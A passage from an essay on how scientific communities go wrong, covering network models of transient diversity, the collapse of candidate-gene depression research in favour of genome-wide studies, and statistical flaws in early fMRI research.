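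The difference between 50% and 50.1% is tiny. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results from the same simulation with larger differences, larger communities and different amounts of data. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Zollman had written that the ranking of the three networks held for any setting. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw it reverse in this model, but for most of the settings they tried, they could not detect a difference between the networks.

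Larger communities also gained less from sparse links. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% treatment, doctors in the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, and doctors in the ring found it in every run. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Sharing less therefore helps only when few people are working on a question, each collects little data, and the methods are close in quality. If the methods are very close, choosing the worse one does little harm. With cure rates of 50.1% and 50%, it means one fewer cure per thousand patients. The effect is more worrying when the problem is hard because samples are small, since the community can then lose a much better method.

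Rosenstock and colleagues point out that the resulting advice would be strange, because it asks researchers to withhold data exactly where data is scarce. They would rather have researchers who keep exploring a less promising option, or an agreed standard for how much data is needed to reject one. In the ten-trial example, researchers can share everything and still cut the risk of dropping the better method from 26% to about 13% by waiting for 100 trials before deciding, or to about 1% by waiting for 500.

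The case for transient diversity has held up better than the case for sparse networks. Rosenstock and colleagues found support for it in all the models they discussed. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now accepts that diversity brings little benefit on easy problems, which people mostly solve on their own. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when their members had less information about one another. So the effect also appears outside simulations, though a short laboratory task is very different from work in a research field.

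### Keeping alternatives alive without hiding results

Modellers have found that several bad habits can preserve diversity, including small amounts of confirmation bias, mild distrust between groups, ignoring colleagues from marginalised groups, and companies keeping their results secret. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) considered which of these mechanisms a real community should want, and rejected most of them. Ignoring people is unjust, and encouraging biased reasoning is risky even if a little of it sometimes helps.

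They also advise against sharing less in general. Scientists want to share, other people's work depends on it, and a community with too few links can split into camps that never agree. They make an exception for temporary isolation as a check on errors. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce images of a black hole separately before comparing them, so that one team's mistake could not influence the others. But those teams were checking the same result by different methods, which is different from continuing to pursue a rival theory.

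Wu and O'Connor put more hope in funders, who can give most of their money to the leading approach and reserve a smaller amount for others. Where experts disagree about which approach is most promising, funders could use a lottery weighted towards the favourites. Researchers who work on less promising approaches are less likely to get credit for a discovery, which is unfair, so Wu and O'Connor suggest compensating them. They also recommend promoting work by scholars whom colleagues tend to overlook, and requiring companies to share their findings, perhaps after a delay.

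Still, more diversity is not always better. Time spent on a poor theory delays better work, and in medicine that delay harms patients. Outsiders can also exploit disagreement. Tobacco companies, for example, funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

The doctors in Zollman's model choose between two fixed treatments, but a research method usually involves several choices that affect one another. Someone training an SAE has to pick a dictionary size, a sparsity penalty and a layer of the model, and the best penalty may depend on the other two. A researcher can then reach a point where changing any one choice makes the results worse, even though a much better combination exists. A community may therefore need to keep working on an approach that really is worse at present, because it could lead to something better.

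Wu simulated this kind of search with methods made up of 20 yes-or-no choices. Two communities of 100 agents start from identical positions. Most of the time, agents try changing one choice and keep the change if it helps. Every few rounds, they also look at their neighbours' methods. In one community, agents copy the best method they can see, while in the other, they copy a randomly chosen neighbour who is doing better than they are.

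The community that copied the best method was ahead early on, but the one that copied any better method usually finished with the higher score. Its members had spread out over several decent methods and improved each before agreeing on one. Extra links hurt the first community, while the second stayed about as accurate. This makes Wu's rule more attractive than sharing less, since researchers can follow everyone's work as long as they don't all switch to the leading method. The advantage was less reliable when agents copied in every round, because they had too little time to develop one method before moving to another.

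But individual researchers may not want to follow the rule. When Wu mixed the two types in one community, the agents who copied the best free-rode on the others' exploration, doing better early on and ending up with the same method as everyone else.

AI tools could push a community towards the same early agreement. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a similar model and gave the agents an AI adviser for some of their choices. When the adviser recommended the same best practice to everybody, the community usually settled too early and did worse in the long run. This uniform advice helped only if agents relied on it moderately and the problem split into parts they could solve more or less separately. Drawing the advice at random from several top solutions helped only with problems that split up this way. Advice tailored to each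 agent's other choices was useful much more widely, because agents in different positions then received different recommendations.

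## Candidate genes for depression, and the method that replaced them

The doctors in Zollman's model go wrong by dropping a good treatment. Researchers on the genetics of depression made the opposite mistake by continuing to work, for about 25 years, on a small set of genes that turned out to have little or nothing to do with the illness. They published many positive results during that time. A different method then attracted at least as many researchers in the same field, and most of its results have held up.

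### Choosing a gene and testing it

In twin studies, genetic differences account for a little over a third of the variation in who becomes depressed. In the 1990s, scanning a person's whole genome cost too much, so researchers had to guess where to look. In a candidate-gene study, a team picks a gene because of what it does in the body, finds a variant in it (a place where people's DNA differs), and checks whether one version is more common in people with depression. A typical study had a few hundred participants.

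The serotonin transporter gene was an obvious candidate because common antidepressants block the protein it encodes, which clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. One variant of the gene, 5-HTTLPR, has a short and a long version, and cells with the short version make less of the protein. The variant was also fairly easy to measure with the laboratory methods of the time, which probably added to its popularity.

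Early studies linked the short version to depression, but attempts to repeat them gave mixed results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues offered an explanation, based on a study that had followed 847 New Zealanders over time. *Depression research* recounts that people with the short version were more likely to become depressed in response to stresses such as divorce or losing a job. In such a gene-by-environment interaction, a gene matters only, or mainly, in certain circumstances. This would explain why earlier studies, which had mixed stressed and unstressed people, disagreed. It also gave researchers a reason to keep studying the gene even though the evidence for a direct link was mixed. By 2018 more than 8,000 papers had cited the 2003 study.

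### Pooling the studies

Researchers tried to settle the matter with meta-analyses, which pool results from multiple studies. The first, by Marcus Munafò and colleagues, included only five studies and did not support the interaction. In 2009 Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies and re-analysed the original data on 10,943 people in ten of those studies. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health release *Much touted depression risk gene may not add to risk after all*, they found that stressful events strongly predicted depression, but the gene made no difference, either alone or in combination with stress.

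Then in 2011 Katja Karg and colleagues pooled 54 studies with 40,749 participants and found strong evidence for the interaction. Taylor and Munafò (2016), in *Triangulating meta-analyses*, trace the disagreement to two choices. The earlier teams had accepted only studies that closely matched Caspi's, while Karg's team accepted many kinds of stress, including hip fractures and medical internships. Karg's team also combined p-values instead of effect sizes. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Combining p-values tests whether there is an effect in any of the studies, so a few very low p-values can make the combined result significant even if those studies measured different things. When Karg's team applied their own method to the studies that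 Munafò and Risch had used, they found nothing significant, which suggests that the choice of studies mattered more than the method of combining them.

A larger group then tried to remove these choices. They published their analysis plan in advance, in *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression* (Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues, 2013). Each participating team then ran the same script on its own data, whether or not the team had already published on the question. *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for 31 datasets and 38,802 people.

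They expressed the interaction as an odds ratio. A value of 1 means that the short version does not change how much stress raises the odds of depression, and a value above 1 supports Caspi's hypothesis. For childhood maltreatment and depression at any time in life, the ratio was 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.21. The same data showed that maltreatment roughly doubled the odds of depression, so the measurements were good enough to detect a known risk. One weakness is that some invited groups declined to take part, though several of them had data that the main analyses could not have used.

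Karg's team and Culverhouse's team each pooled data from about 40,000 people and reached opposite conclusions. Culverhouse's result is more trustworthy because the team fixed its analysis in advance and included unpublished data. Some data that earlier meta-analyses had counted in favour of the interaction no longer supported it when every dataset was analysed with the same statistical model.

### Eighteen genes and 620,000 people

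Richard Border and colleagues (2019) searched the literature from 1991 to 2016 and tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied in connection with depression at least ten times. The serotonin transporter variant featured in 38% of the studies they identified. For 16 of the 18 genes, most researchers had concentrated on a single variant.

The team preregistered its analysis and used data from UK Biobank, a health database of half a million British volunteers, and from an international consortium that pooled data on depression. Sample sizes ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 depending on the question, with 621,214 people in all. The team defined depression in eight ways, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes, and used five measures of hardship, such as childhood abuse, trauma in adulthood and poverty. For each variant, it ran up to eight tests of a direct effect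 and 32 tests of an interaction. It set the significance threshold at 0.05 divided by 16, or about 0.003. This allowed for the number of variants but not for the number of tests on each one, which made it easier for a candidate to pass.

One direct effect passed, and none of the interactions did. Each copy of one version of the COMT gene was associated with a current severity score about 2% lower, an effect so small that testing it reliably would take more than 100,000 people.

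Border and colleagues also tested whether researchers had at least picked the right genes. They scored every gene using all the common variants in and around it, then compared the 18 candidates with all the other genes. As a set, the candidates were no more strongly linked to depression than the rest. One candidate, DRD2, was linked to depression in the consortium's data but not in UK Biobank.

An observer in 2016 should therefore have assigned a likelihood ratio of about 1 to the fact that hundreds of papers had concentrated on these 18 genes. Border and colleagues call the original choices defensible given what psychiatrists knew in the 1990s, but 25 years of further work did little to correct them.

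### How hundreds of papers could agree

The real effects of single variants are much smaller than researchers had assumed. The strongest variant known in 2018 raises the odds of depression by about 4%. A study needs about 34,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, but the median gene-by-environment study of the 2000s had 345. A study that size has about a 6% chance of producing a significant result, compared with 5% for a variant with no effect. A significant result therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and about one in five significant results points in the wrong direction. To reach significance, the study has to overestimate the effect about sevenfold. Interactions, which gene-by-environment studies test for, are usually harder to detect than direct effects.

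Taylor and Munafò estimated a higher average power for the serotonin transporter studies, about 17%, from the pattern of significant p-values. At that power, a positive result is 3.4 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and ten independent positive results would multiply the odds that it is true by about 200,000. So low power alone cannot explain how the field went wrong. If researchers had published every study at 17% power, more than four-fifths of the papers would have reported no effect, even if every hypothesis were true.

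Laramie Duncan was preparing her own gene-by-environment study when she noticed something odd in the literature, and with Matthew Keller she reviewed all 103 such studies published in psychiatry from 2000 to 2009. Medical Xpress' *Improvements are needed for accuracy in gene-by-environment interaction studies* (2011) gives their main result, that 96% of first reports were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. Those percentages represent 45 of 47 first reports and 10 of 37 replication attempts. The other 19 studies differed too much from the originals for a fair comparison.

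If nearly every first report is positive whether or not the effect is real, a first report provides little evidence of the effect, much like the agreement of Goldman's blind follower of a guru. The successful replications are not very reassuring either, because they had a median of 154 participants, while the failed ones had 377. If the effect were real, the larger studies should have succeeded more often.

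Duncan and Keller mostly blame publication bias. Journals prefer striking results, and authors often don't submit the others. If a hundred teams test a useless variant, about five get a significant result by chance, and if only those five publish, every published study reports an effect. More teams produce more of these false positives. Taylor and Munafò found no clear sign of selective reporting in the serotonin transporter studies, but their method uses only significant results, so it cannot count unpublished null results.

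Researchers could also find a positive result by analysing the same data in several ways. *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* points out that they can often define the gene, the environment and the outcome in more than one way. For nine of the 16 famous variants that Border and colleagues studied, at least one of the 32 interaction tests had a p-value below 0.05. A team that ran all 32 tests and wrote up only the best one could have announced an interaction for each of those nine, even though the data contained no convincing interaction.

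This freedom also made it unclear what counted as a replication. The three smallest p-values that Karg's team pooled came from studies of childhood trauma, hurricane survivors and people caring for relatives with dementia. Duncan and Keller had classed all three as failures to replicate Caspi:

- In the trauma study, the overall measure of childhood adversity showed no interaction, though one of its four parts, sexual abuse, did.
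- Among the hurricane survivors, the result depended on a third factor, how much social support people had.
- Among the carers, women showed Caspi's pattern and men showed the reverse.

About a dozen of the 27 failed replications had found a significant result of this kind, so a reader skimming the abstracts could easily have counted them as support. Taylor and Munafò found weak evidence of a real effect in the literature as a whole, but it disappeared when they removed the smallest p-values.

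Many of the papers were not independent evidence. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?* reviewed 315 papers published from 2002 to 2015 on gene-by-environment interactions in human behaviour and mental health, and found that about 70% used samples that also appeared in other reports. A chance pattern in one group of volunteers could therefore support several papers.

In *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, Hewitt (2011) told readers of *Behavior Genetics* that the literature was full of reports that had not stood up to rigorous replication. Yet Border and colleagues found no decline in the popularity of candidate-gene research on depression up to 2016. In the urn game, one unfavourable public signal can stop a cascade. In depression research, people could answer an unfavourable result by pointing to a newer positive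 one, or by proposing that the gene mattered only under some other kind of stress. The habit is still common in neighbouring areas. *Candidate gene-environment interactions in substance abuse* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2023) reviewed 44 studies, 38 of which had reported an interaction.

### Was stress measured badly?

Moffitt and Caspi did not accept that the interaction had failed. In *Bias in a protocol for a meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression* (2014), they objected to Culverhouse's plan four years before the results appeared. The hypothesis is that stress leads to depression in people with the short version, so a test has to establish that the stress came first. Depression also causes stressful events, such as divorce, so a survey that asks whether someone has ever been depressed and ever been through a crisis can't show which came first. In Caspi and Moffitt's 2003 data, the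 interaction had appeared only when the stress preceded the depression.

They also argued that large studies tend to measure things badly, and that more data does not help if the data are invalid. Interviewing people face to face and following them for years is expensive, so the studies that do it are usually small, while large studies rely on questionnaires and participants' memories. By their account, people asked to look back over their lives fail to report at least half of all cases of depression. Culverhouse's plan excluded any study with fewer than 300 participants, which in their view removed many of the best ones.

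This is a serious argument, and a sample of 38,802 people does not answer it by itself. Culverhouse and colleagues answered most of it with further analyses. They looked separately at studies that had recorded the order of events, and at stress known to have occurred within the five years before the depression. They also restricted the diagnosis to standard psychiatric criteria. None of these analyses showed a convincing interaction. Where they could estimate the effect of adding Caspi's 2003 results, the combined result was still not statistically significant. They also point to a study in Christchurch, New Zealand, that did not find the interaction. It followed a group of similar size from birth, on the same island as Caspi's participants, and used nearly identical measures.

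Border and colleagues simulated the effect of bad measurement. They found that even if half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma had been decided by coin toss, they would almost certainly have detected effects that a study of 1,000 people has a 50% chance of detecting. The simulation covers random error, but not the systematic error that worried Moffitt and Caspi, such as depressed people remembering more bad events.

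Later defenders narrowed the claim. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies, found an interaction with long-lasting stress (odds ratio 1.43) but none with short-term stress (1.01). This might be right, but childhood maltreatment is often long-lasting, and Culverhouse's figure for it was 1.05 in 21,135 people. A difference between two kinds of stress is also the sort of pattern that turns up by chance when researchers can divide the data in many ways. Even if the interaction exists for long-lasting stress, most of the earlier positive papers were wrong about which kinds of stress it involves.

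### Testing the whole genome

From the mid-2000s, cheap DNA chips let researchers look for genes linked to an illness without choosing candidates beforehand. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), they measure hundreds of thousands of variants in each person, infer millions more from them, and test every one for a link with the illness. A null result for one gene can't go unpublished, because the same scan covers them all.

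So many tests need a stricter threshold. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so the millions of tests amount to about a million independent ones in people of European ancestry. If no variant had any effect, the usual threshold of 0.05 would still produce about 50,000 false positives. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives the standard threshold:

0.05 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

With this threshold, the chance of even one false positive in a whole scan is about 5%.

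The stricter threshold makes a positive result much stronger evidence. Suppose that one variant in a thousand has a real effect, and that a GWAS has a 10% chance of detecting any given one. A result that passes the threshold then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.00000005, or two million, so the effect is 99.95% likely to be real. With a candidate-gene study's 17% power and 0.05 threshold, that probability is about 0.3%. Even if biological reasoning had improved the starting odds tenfold, it would be about 3%.

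Researchers needed far more participants than one group could recruit if they were to have any chance of passing such a threshold, so they formed consortia in which each group ran an agreed analysis and contributed the results. Journals also came to expect findings to be replicated in separate people, with the same variant and the same direction of effect. Having many groups was useful in itself because each one added participants to a shared test, whereas in the candidate-gene literature a new group usually added another small study with its own choice of analysis.

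The table shows the largest depression studies at four points. The samples overlap, so these are not four independent tests.

| Year | People with depression | Comparison group | Associations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 9,240 | 9,519 | 0 |
| 2018 | 135,458 | 344,901 | 44 |
| 2019 | 246,363 | 561,190 | 102 |
| 2025 | 688,808 | 4,364,225 | 697 |

The first row illustrates Zollman's problem. In 2013 the candidate-gene literature contained hundreds of positive results, while a GWAS of nearly 19,000 people had found nothing. Someone choosing between the methods by their record of discoveries would have chosen the wrong one. Researchers continued with GWAS partly because it was already working for other illnesses and they could calculate that their samples were still too small.

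Most of the later discoveries have replicated. In 2019 David Howard and colleagues checked their 102 depression variants in a separate sample of 1.3 million people, and 87 replicated. Cameron Palmer and Itsik Pe'er (2017) examined 39 GWAS of measurable traits such as height or cholesterol. These studies all reported their replication samples accurately and used people of similar ancestry. Given the size of each effect and sample, Palmer and Pe'er expected 458 of 707 associations to replicate, and 457 did.

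That comparison with expectation matters more than the raw rate. Border and colleagues tested 16 leading GWAS variants in a smaller sample, which had little power to detect such small effects, and calculated that between two and seven should replicate. Three did. That rate of 19% is lower than the 27% that Duncan and Keller found for candidate genes, but it is within the expected range, so the failures are little evidence against the variants.

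The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium's 2025 study used data from 29 countries and found 697 associations at 635 places in the genome, 293 of them new. This supports the structure claim for GWAS, since the method finds real differences. The usefulness claim is weaker so far, because a score that adds up a person's variants explains at most 5.8% of the variation in risk among people of European ancestry, and less in other groups, so it predicts little about any one person's risk. The results also make the old hopes for single genes look unrealistic. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, describes it as "statistically unlikely" that one common variant will reliably show a large interaction with something as hard to measure as exercise.

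Even a replicated association may not be specific to major depression. Many large samples count people as depressed if they say they once saw a doctor about low mood. Na Cai and colleagues (2020) found that studies using loose definitions like this find many variants that are not specific to major depression. Those variants would replicate in a second sample with an equally loose definition, so replication would not reveal the problem.

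### A bias that replication repeated

Research on height is the clearest case of this. Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. Starting in 2012, several groups reported that variants linked to greater height were more common in the north than random drift could explain, and concluded that natural selection had favoured tall people there. They used different statistical tests and repeatedly got the same result. The signal grew stronger when they included thousands of variants that had fallen short of the genome-wide threshold.

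Most of these groups took their estimates of each variant's effect from the same consortium, GIANT, which had combined dozens of studies from different parts of Europe. In 2019 two teams, led by Mashaal Sohail and Jeremy Berg, repeated the work with estimates from UK Biobank, whose participants come from one country and have more similar ancestry. The evidence for selection became much weaker or disappeared.

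The cause was a bias called population stratification. Many variants are more common in northern Europe for reasons unrelated to height. If a study mixes northerners and southerners, those variants will seem to make people taller. Researchers adjust for ancestry, but in GIANT the adjustment had left a little of the bias behind.

The leftover error was tiny for any single variant, but the tests for selection added up thousands of variants, and errors in the same direction accumulate much faster than random ones. If each of 10,000 estimates has a typical random error of 1 unit and a shared bias of 0.05 units, the random errors partly cancel and total about 100 units, while the bias adds up to 500.

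Each new paper based on GIANT's estimates made it less likely that the signal came from a mistake in one statistical test, but none could reveal a mistake in the estimates themselves. Several papers on the same released set of sparse autoencoders would have the same weakness.

An analysis of siblings should have caught the error, because full siblings have the same ancestry and comparing them with each other removes the north–south difference. Instead, the analysis seemed to confirm the selection signal. Researchers later found that a computing error had reintroduced the bias.

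The individual links between variants and height replicated much better. Most of the strong associations GIANT had reported also appeared in UK Biobank, with similar effects.

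## Early brain imaging: a sound instrument with unreliable uses

The height studies all made the same error because they relied on the same estimates. Brain-imaging researchers also shared their tools, mainly functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where brain activity changes while a person does something. Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump* reports that the number of papers citing fMRI in the PubMed database rose from under 200 in 1995 to over 6,700 in 2015.

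It is unclear what that growth could be evidence for, because an fMRI result depends on the scanner, the software that analyses the scans, and the type of question the researchers ask. The scanner turned out to be sound, but the standard software had a serious fault in some settings. One popular type of finding, which links differences between people's brains to differences in their personality or abilities, was mostly unreliable at the usual sample sizes.

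### From blood oxygen to a coloured map

An fMRI scanner detects the firing of nerve cells indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When cells in one part of the brain become more active, more blood flows there and brings more oxygen than the cells use. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, so the scanner can detect the change a few seconds later.

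Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, describe how researchers get from this signal to a map:

1. The scanner divides its image into small blocks called voxels, usually between 40,000 and 500,000 of them, and measures the signal in each one every two or three seconds.
2. Software averages each voxel with its neighbours to reduce noise, and usually reshapes each person's brain to match a standard one.
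3. The person switches between two tasks, such as reading words and looking at patterns. For each voxel, the software tests whether the signal differed between the tasks. Researchers need the comparison because almost any task engages most of the brain.
4. The researchers choose a threshold, and the software colours the voxels that pass it.

A coloured patch therefore means that those voxels passed a statistical test. Uncoloured regions may have responded too, but not strongly enough to pass.

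### A dead salmon passes the test

Early studies often used a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel. At that threshold, an image with 130,000 voxels will contain about 130 false positives even if there is no real effect in any voxel. Researchers have to correct for the number of tests, as they do in genome-wide studies.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* that brain imaging can produce false positives when researchers don't correct for the number of statistical tests. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during the rests in between. Using a threshold of p < 0.001 and requiring at least three voxels together, they found a cluster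 of activity in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. When they corrected for the number of tests, they found no activity, even when they allowed a 25% chance of a false positive instead of the usual 5%.

A scan of one fish can't show how many published findings were wrong. But Bennett and colleagues also checked five journals and found that 143 of 490 fMRI studies (29%) had not used a proper correction. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had not used one. Every major software package already offered the corrections, so neither the scanner nor the software was to blame. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers skipped the corrections because they were reluctant to lose results.

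### Correlations that were too high

Correcting for the number of tests reduces false positives, but it doesn't make the reported effect sizes accurate. Vul and colleagues noticed that many studies reported extremely strong correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion. In one study of 13 people, distress at social rejection had a correlation of 0.88 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one) with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex.

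Such figures are suspicious because noisy measurements weaken any correlation. The expected value is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where reliability is how well a measure agrees with itself when researchers repeat it. Vul and colleagues estimated that personality questionnaires rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and fMRI signals rarely above 0.7. Even if brain activity and personality were perfectly related, the expected correlation would be only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Many published correlations were higher.

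Vul and colleagues asked researchers how they had calculated the correlations in 55 brain-imaging articles, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated activity in every voxel of a region with a personality measure, kept the voxels with the strongest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. Vul and colleagues applied the same method to the temperature on an Alaskan island and the prices of 3,315 stocks and other securities over ten trading days. By keeping only the best matches, they got a correlation of −0.87, which would be useless for predicting prices on the eleventh day.

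Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* that this misdescribed the method. They argued that researchers run one valid test to find where activity is reliably related to a trait, and that the correlation they report afterwards only describes that test's result. They also calculated from Vul's survey that the practice inflated correlations by only about 0.12.

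They have a point that reusing the data to describe a result does not make the result false, provided researchers correct properly for the number of tests. But 0.12 is probably too low an estimate of how much the correlations were exaggerated. Vul and colleagues had pointed out that even the properly measured correlations in their survey came mostly from studies that found something significant. With such small samples, correlations much below 0.5 would often have missed the significance threshold, so the comparison group was inflated too.

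In a third paper, *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), Yarkoni agreed with Vul that the correlations were grossly inflated, but mostly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.1, any significant correlation in the right direction overstates it about fourfold or more, however careful the researchers are. The table shows how the overstatement changes with sample size.

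| People in the study | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1 | Minimum overstatement if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 8% | 4 times |
| 100 | 0.20 | 17% | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 89% | none |

In the smallest study, about one in ten significant results would also have the wrong sign. A stricter significance threshold makes the exaggeration worse. At p < 0.001, a correlation in a study of 25 people must be at least 0.62 to count as significant, which is at least six times the true value. Researchers who corrected for the number of tests, as the salmon study recommended, therefore got fewer false positives but exaggerated the real effects more.

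Vul and colleagues recommended using half of each person's scans to choose voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. This removes the bias from scanner noise that happened to favour the chosen voxels, but not the bias from which 25 people happened to take part, because the same people appear in both halves.

In 2013 Katherine Button and colleagues estimated the statistical power of neuroscience studies. According to *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*, they took 48 meta-analyses covering 730 studies, treated each pooled result as the true effect, and calculated how likely each study had been to detect it. They put the median power of neuroimaging studies at 8%, little better than the roughly 6% of a typical gene-by-environment study.

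The 8% figure came from studies of brain volume, so it does not apply directly to fMRI. In *Power-up*, Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) also warned against summarising all of neuroscience with one number. They found that power varied widely between subfields and was extremely low where the meta-analysis had found no effect. Low power means little there, because no sample is large enough to detect an effect that doesn't exist.

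Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, avoided this problem by calculating power for fixed effect sizes. Median power in cognitive neuroscience was 11% for small effects, 40% for medium ones and 70% for large ones. The same sample sizes could therefore be adequate for detecting large effects but far too small for detecting subtle ones.

### A fault in the standard software

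Researchers who corrected for the number of tests usually did so using clusters, which are groups of neighbouring voxels. The software first keeps every voxel that passes an initial threshold, such as p < 0.01 or p < 0.001. It then reports a cluster only if noise alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. To calculate that probability, the software needs a model of how noise in one voxel is related to noise in nearby voxels.

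Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested that model on real scans in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015). They analysed scans of 396 healthy people at rest as if the people had been doing a task at certain times. They drew random groups and looked for activity during the pretend task, or for differences between two groups. Anything they found was a false positive. Across nearly two million analyses with the three most common software packages, the expected false positive rate was 5%. For clusters defined with an initial threshold of 0.01, the actual rate was as high as 60%, and they reported up to 70% in the version published in 2016.

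The software assumed that the similarity between voxels fades quickly with distance, and at the same rate throughout the brain. In real scans it fades more slowly and unevenly, so noise forms larger clusters than this assumption implies. An initial threshold of 0.001 worked much better, though the error rate was usually still above 5%. Eklund and colleagues got accurate results in comparisons between two groups by shuffling people between the groups many times and measuring how large the clusters became by chance. Interpretability researchers later used a similar idea to check their methods against randomised models.

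Many researchers used an even less reliable informal rule, under which they accepted any cluster of at least ten voxels that each passed p < 0.001. With this rule, all but one of the software tools produced a false positive in 50% to 90% of analyses.

News reports said the 2016 paper cast doubt on 40,000 studies, a figure that came from the paper itself. Thomas Nichols soon regretted the figure. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), he started from the 40,000 papers that mentioned fMRI and estimated that 80% contained original data, 59% of those corrected for the number of tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used an initial threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,500 papers. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) lowered the estimate to about 2,500 out of 23,000. Not all of these are wrong, because a strong effect would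 survive a better analysis. Nichols was also concerned about some 13,000 papers that had used no correction.

Few studies used the settings that produced the highest error rate, 70%, according to BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable*. Rates of 10% to 20% were more usual for the common test of whether a region is active during a task. Other critics said the pretend tasks had been unrealistic. Eklund and colleagues tried new designs, with two tasks and longer rests, and got much the same error rates.

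Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, objected that the cluster method fails only with a low initial threshold, and that this was already well known. Statisticians may have known it, but FSL, one of the three packages, used 0.01 as its default. In Nichols's breakdown of 480 studies by software and threshold, 65% of the 68 studies that used FSL had an initial threshold of 0.01, compared with only 7% of the 298 that used SPM, which had a default of 0.001. Most FSL users had probably kept the default, so the number of laboratories using 0.01 was hardly any evidence that it was a good choice.

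### Seventy teams, one dataset

Even with sound software, researchers have to make many choices, such as how much to smooth the images and which scans to exclude. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) tested how much these choices matter. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how seventy teams each received the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk and answered the same nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a certain brain region was related to a certain feature of the task.

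No two teams analysed the data in the same way. The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84% for one question, about 6% for three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. If only one team had studied one of those last five questions, the answer would have depended heavily on which team it was.

The teams agreed more than their answers suggest. Many of them produced similar maps before applying a threshold, and combining the maps showed agreement on several active regions. Much of the disagreement arose when teams converted their maps into yes-or-no answers. This is reassuring about the scanner, but less so about papers that report only the final answer. Even complete agreement would have been limited evidence, since all 70 teams analyzed data from the same 108 people.

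Researchers are still working out which decisions cause the differences. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) released the results of analysing scans of 1,080 people in 24 typical ways, and called the root causes of the variation an open question.

### Thousands of people

By 2022 researchers had enough data to measure how strongly brains and behaviour are related across the population. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used three datasets covering about 50,000 people. Their main analysis covered 3,928 children aged nine or ten. They measured the thickness of the brain's outer layer and how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together at rest. They then correlated these with 41 other measures, including cognitive ability and mental health.

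Half of the correlations were no stronger than 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The strongest correlation that replicated in other children was 0.16. Marek and colleagues found similar results in two datasets of adults when they compared samples of the same size.

The typical imaging study has about 25 people. In samples of that size, even the strongest correlations could be off by 0.52 in either direction, so two laboratories could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same relationship. Only about 5% of replication attempts succeeded with fewer than 500 people, and only 25% succeeded with nearly 2,000. Some of these failures involved real effects that the second sample was too small to detect. By one calculation, a study would need about 9,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 after correcting for the number of tests. At roughly $1,000 an hour,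 scanning that many people for just one hour each would cost about $9.5 million.

More precise measurements would not help much, because the thickness measurements were already highly repeatable (reliability above 0.96) and their correlations with behaviour were still tiny. An accurate instrument can still be of little use for a particular question if the relationship researchers are looking for is weak.

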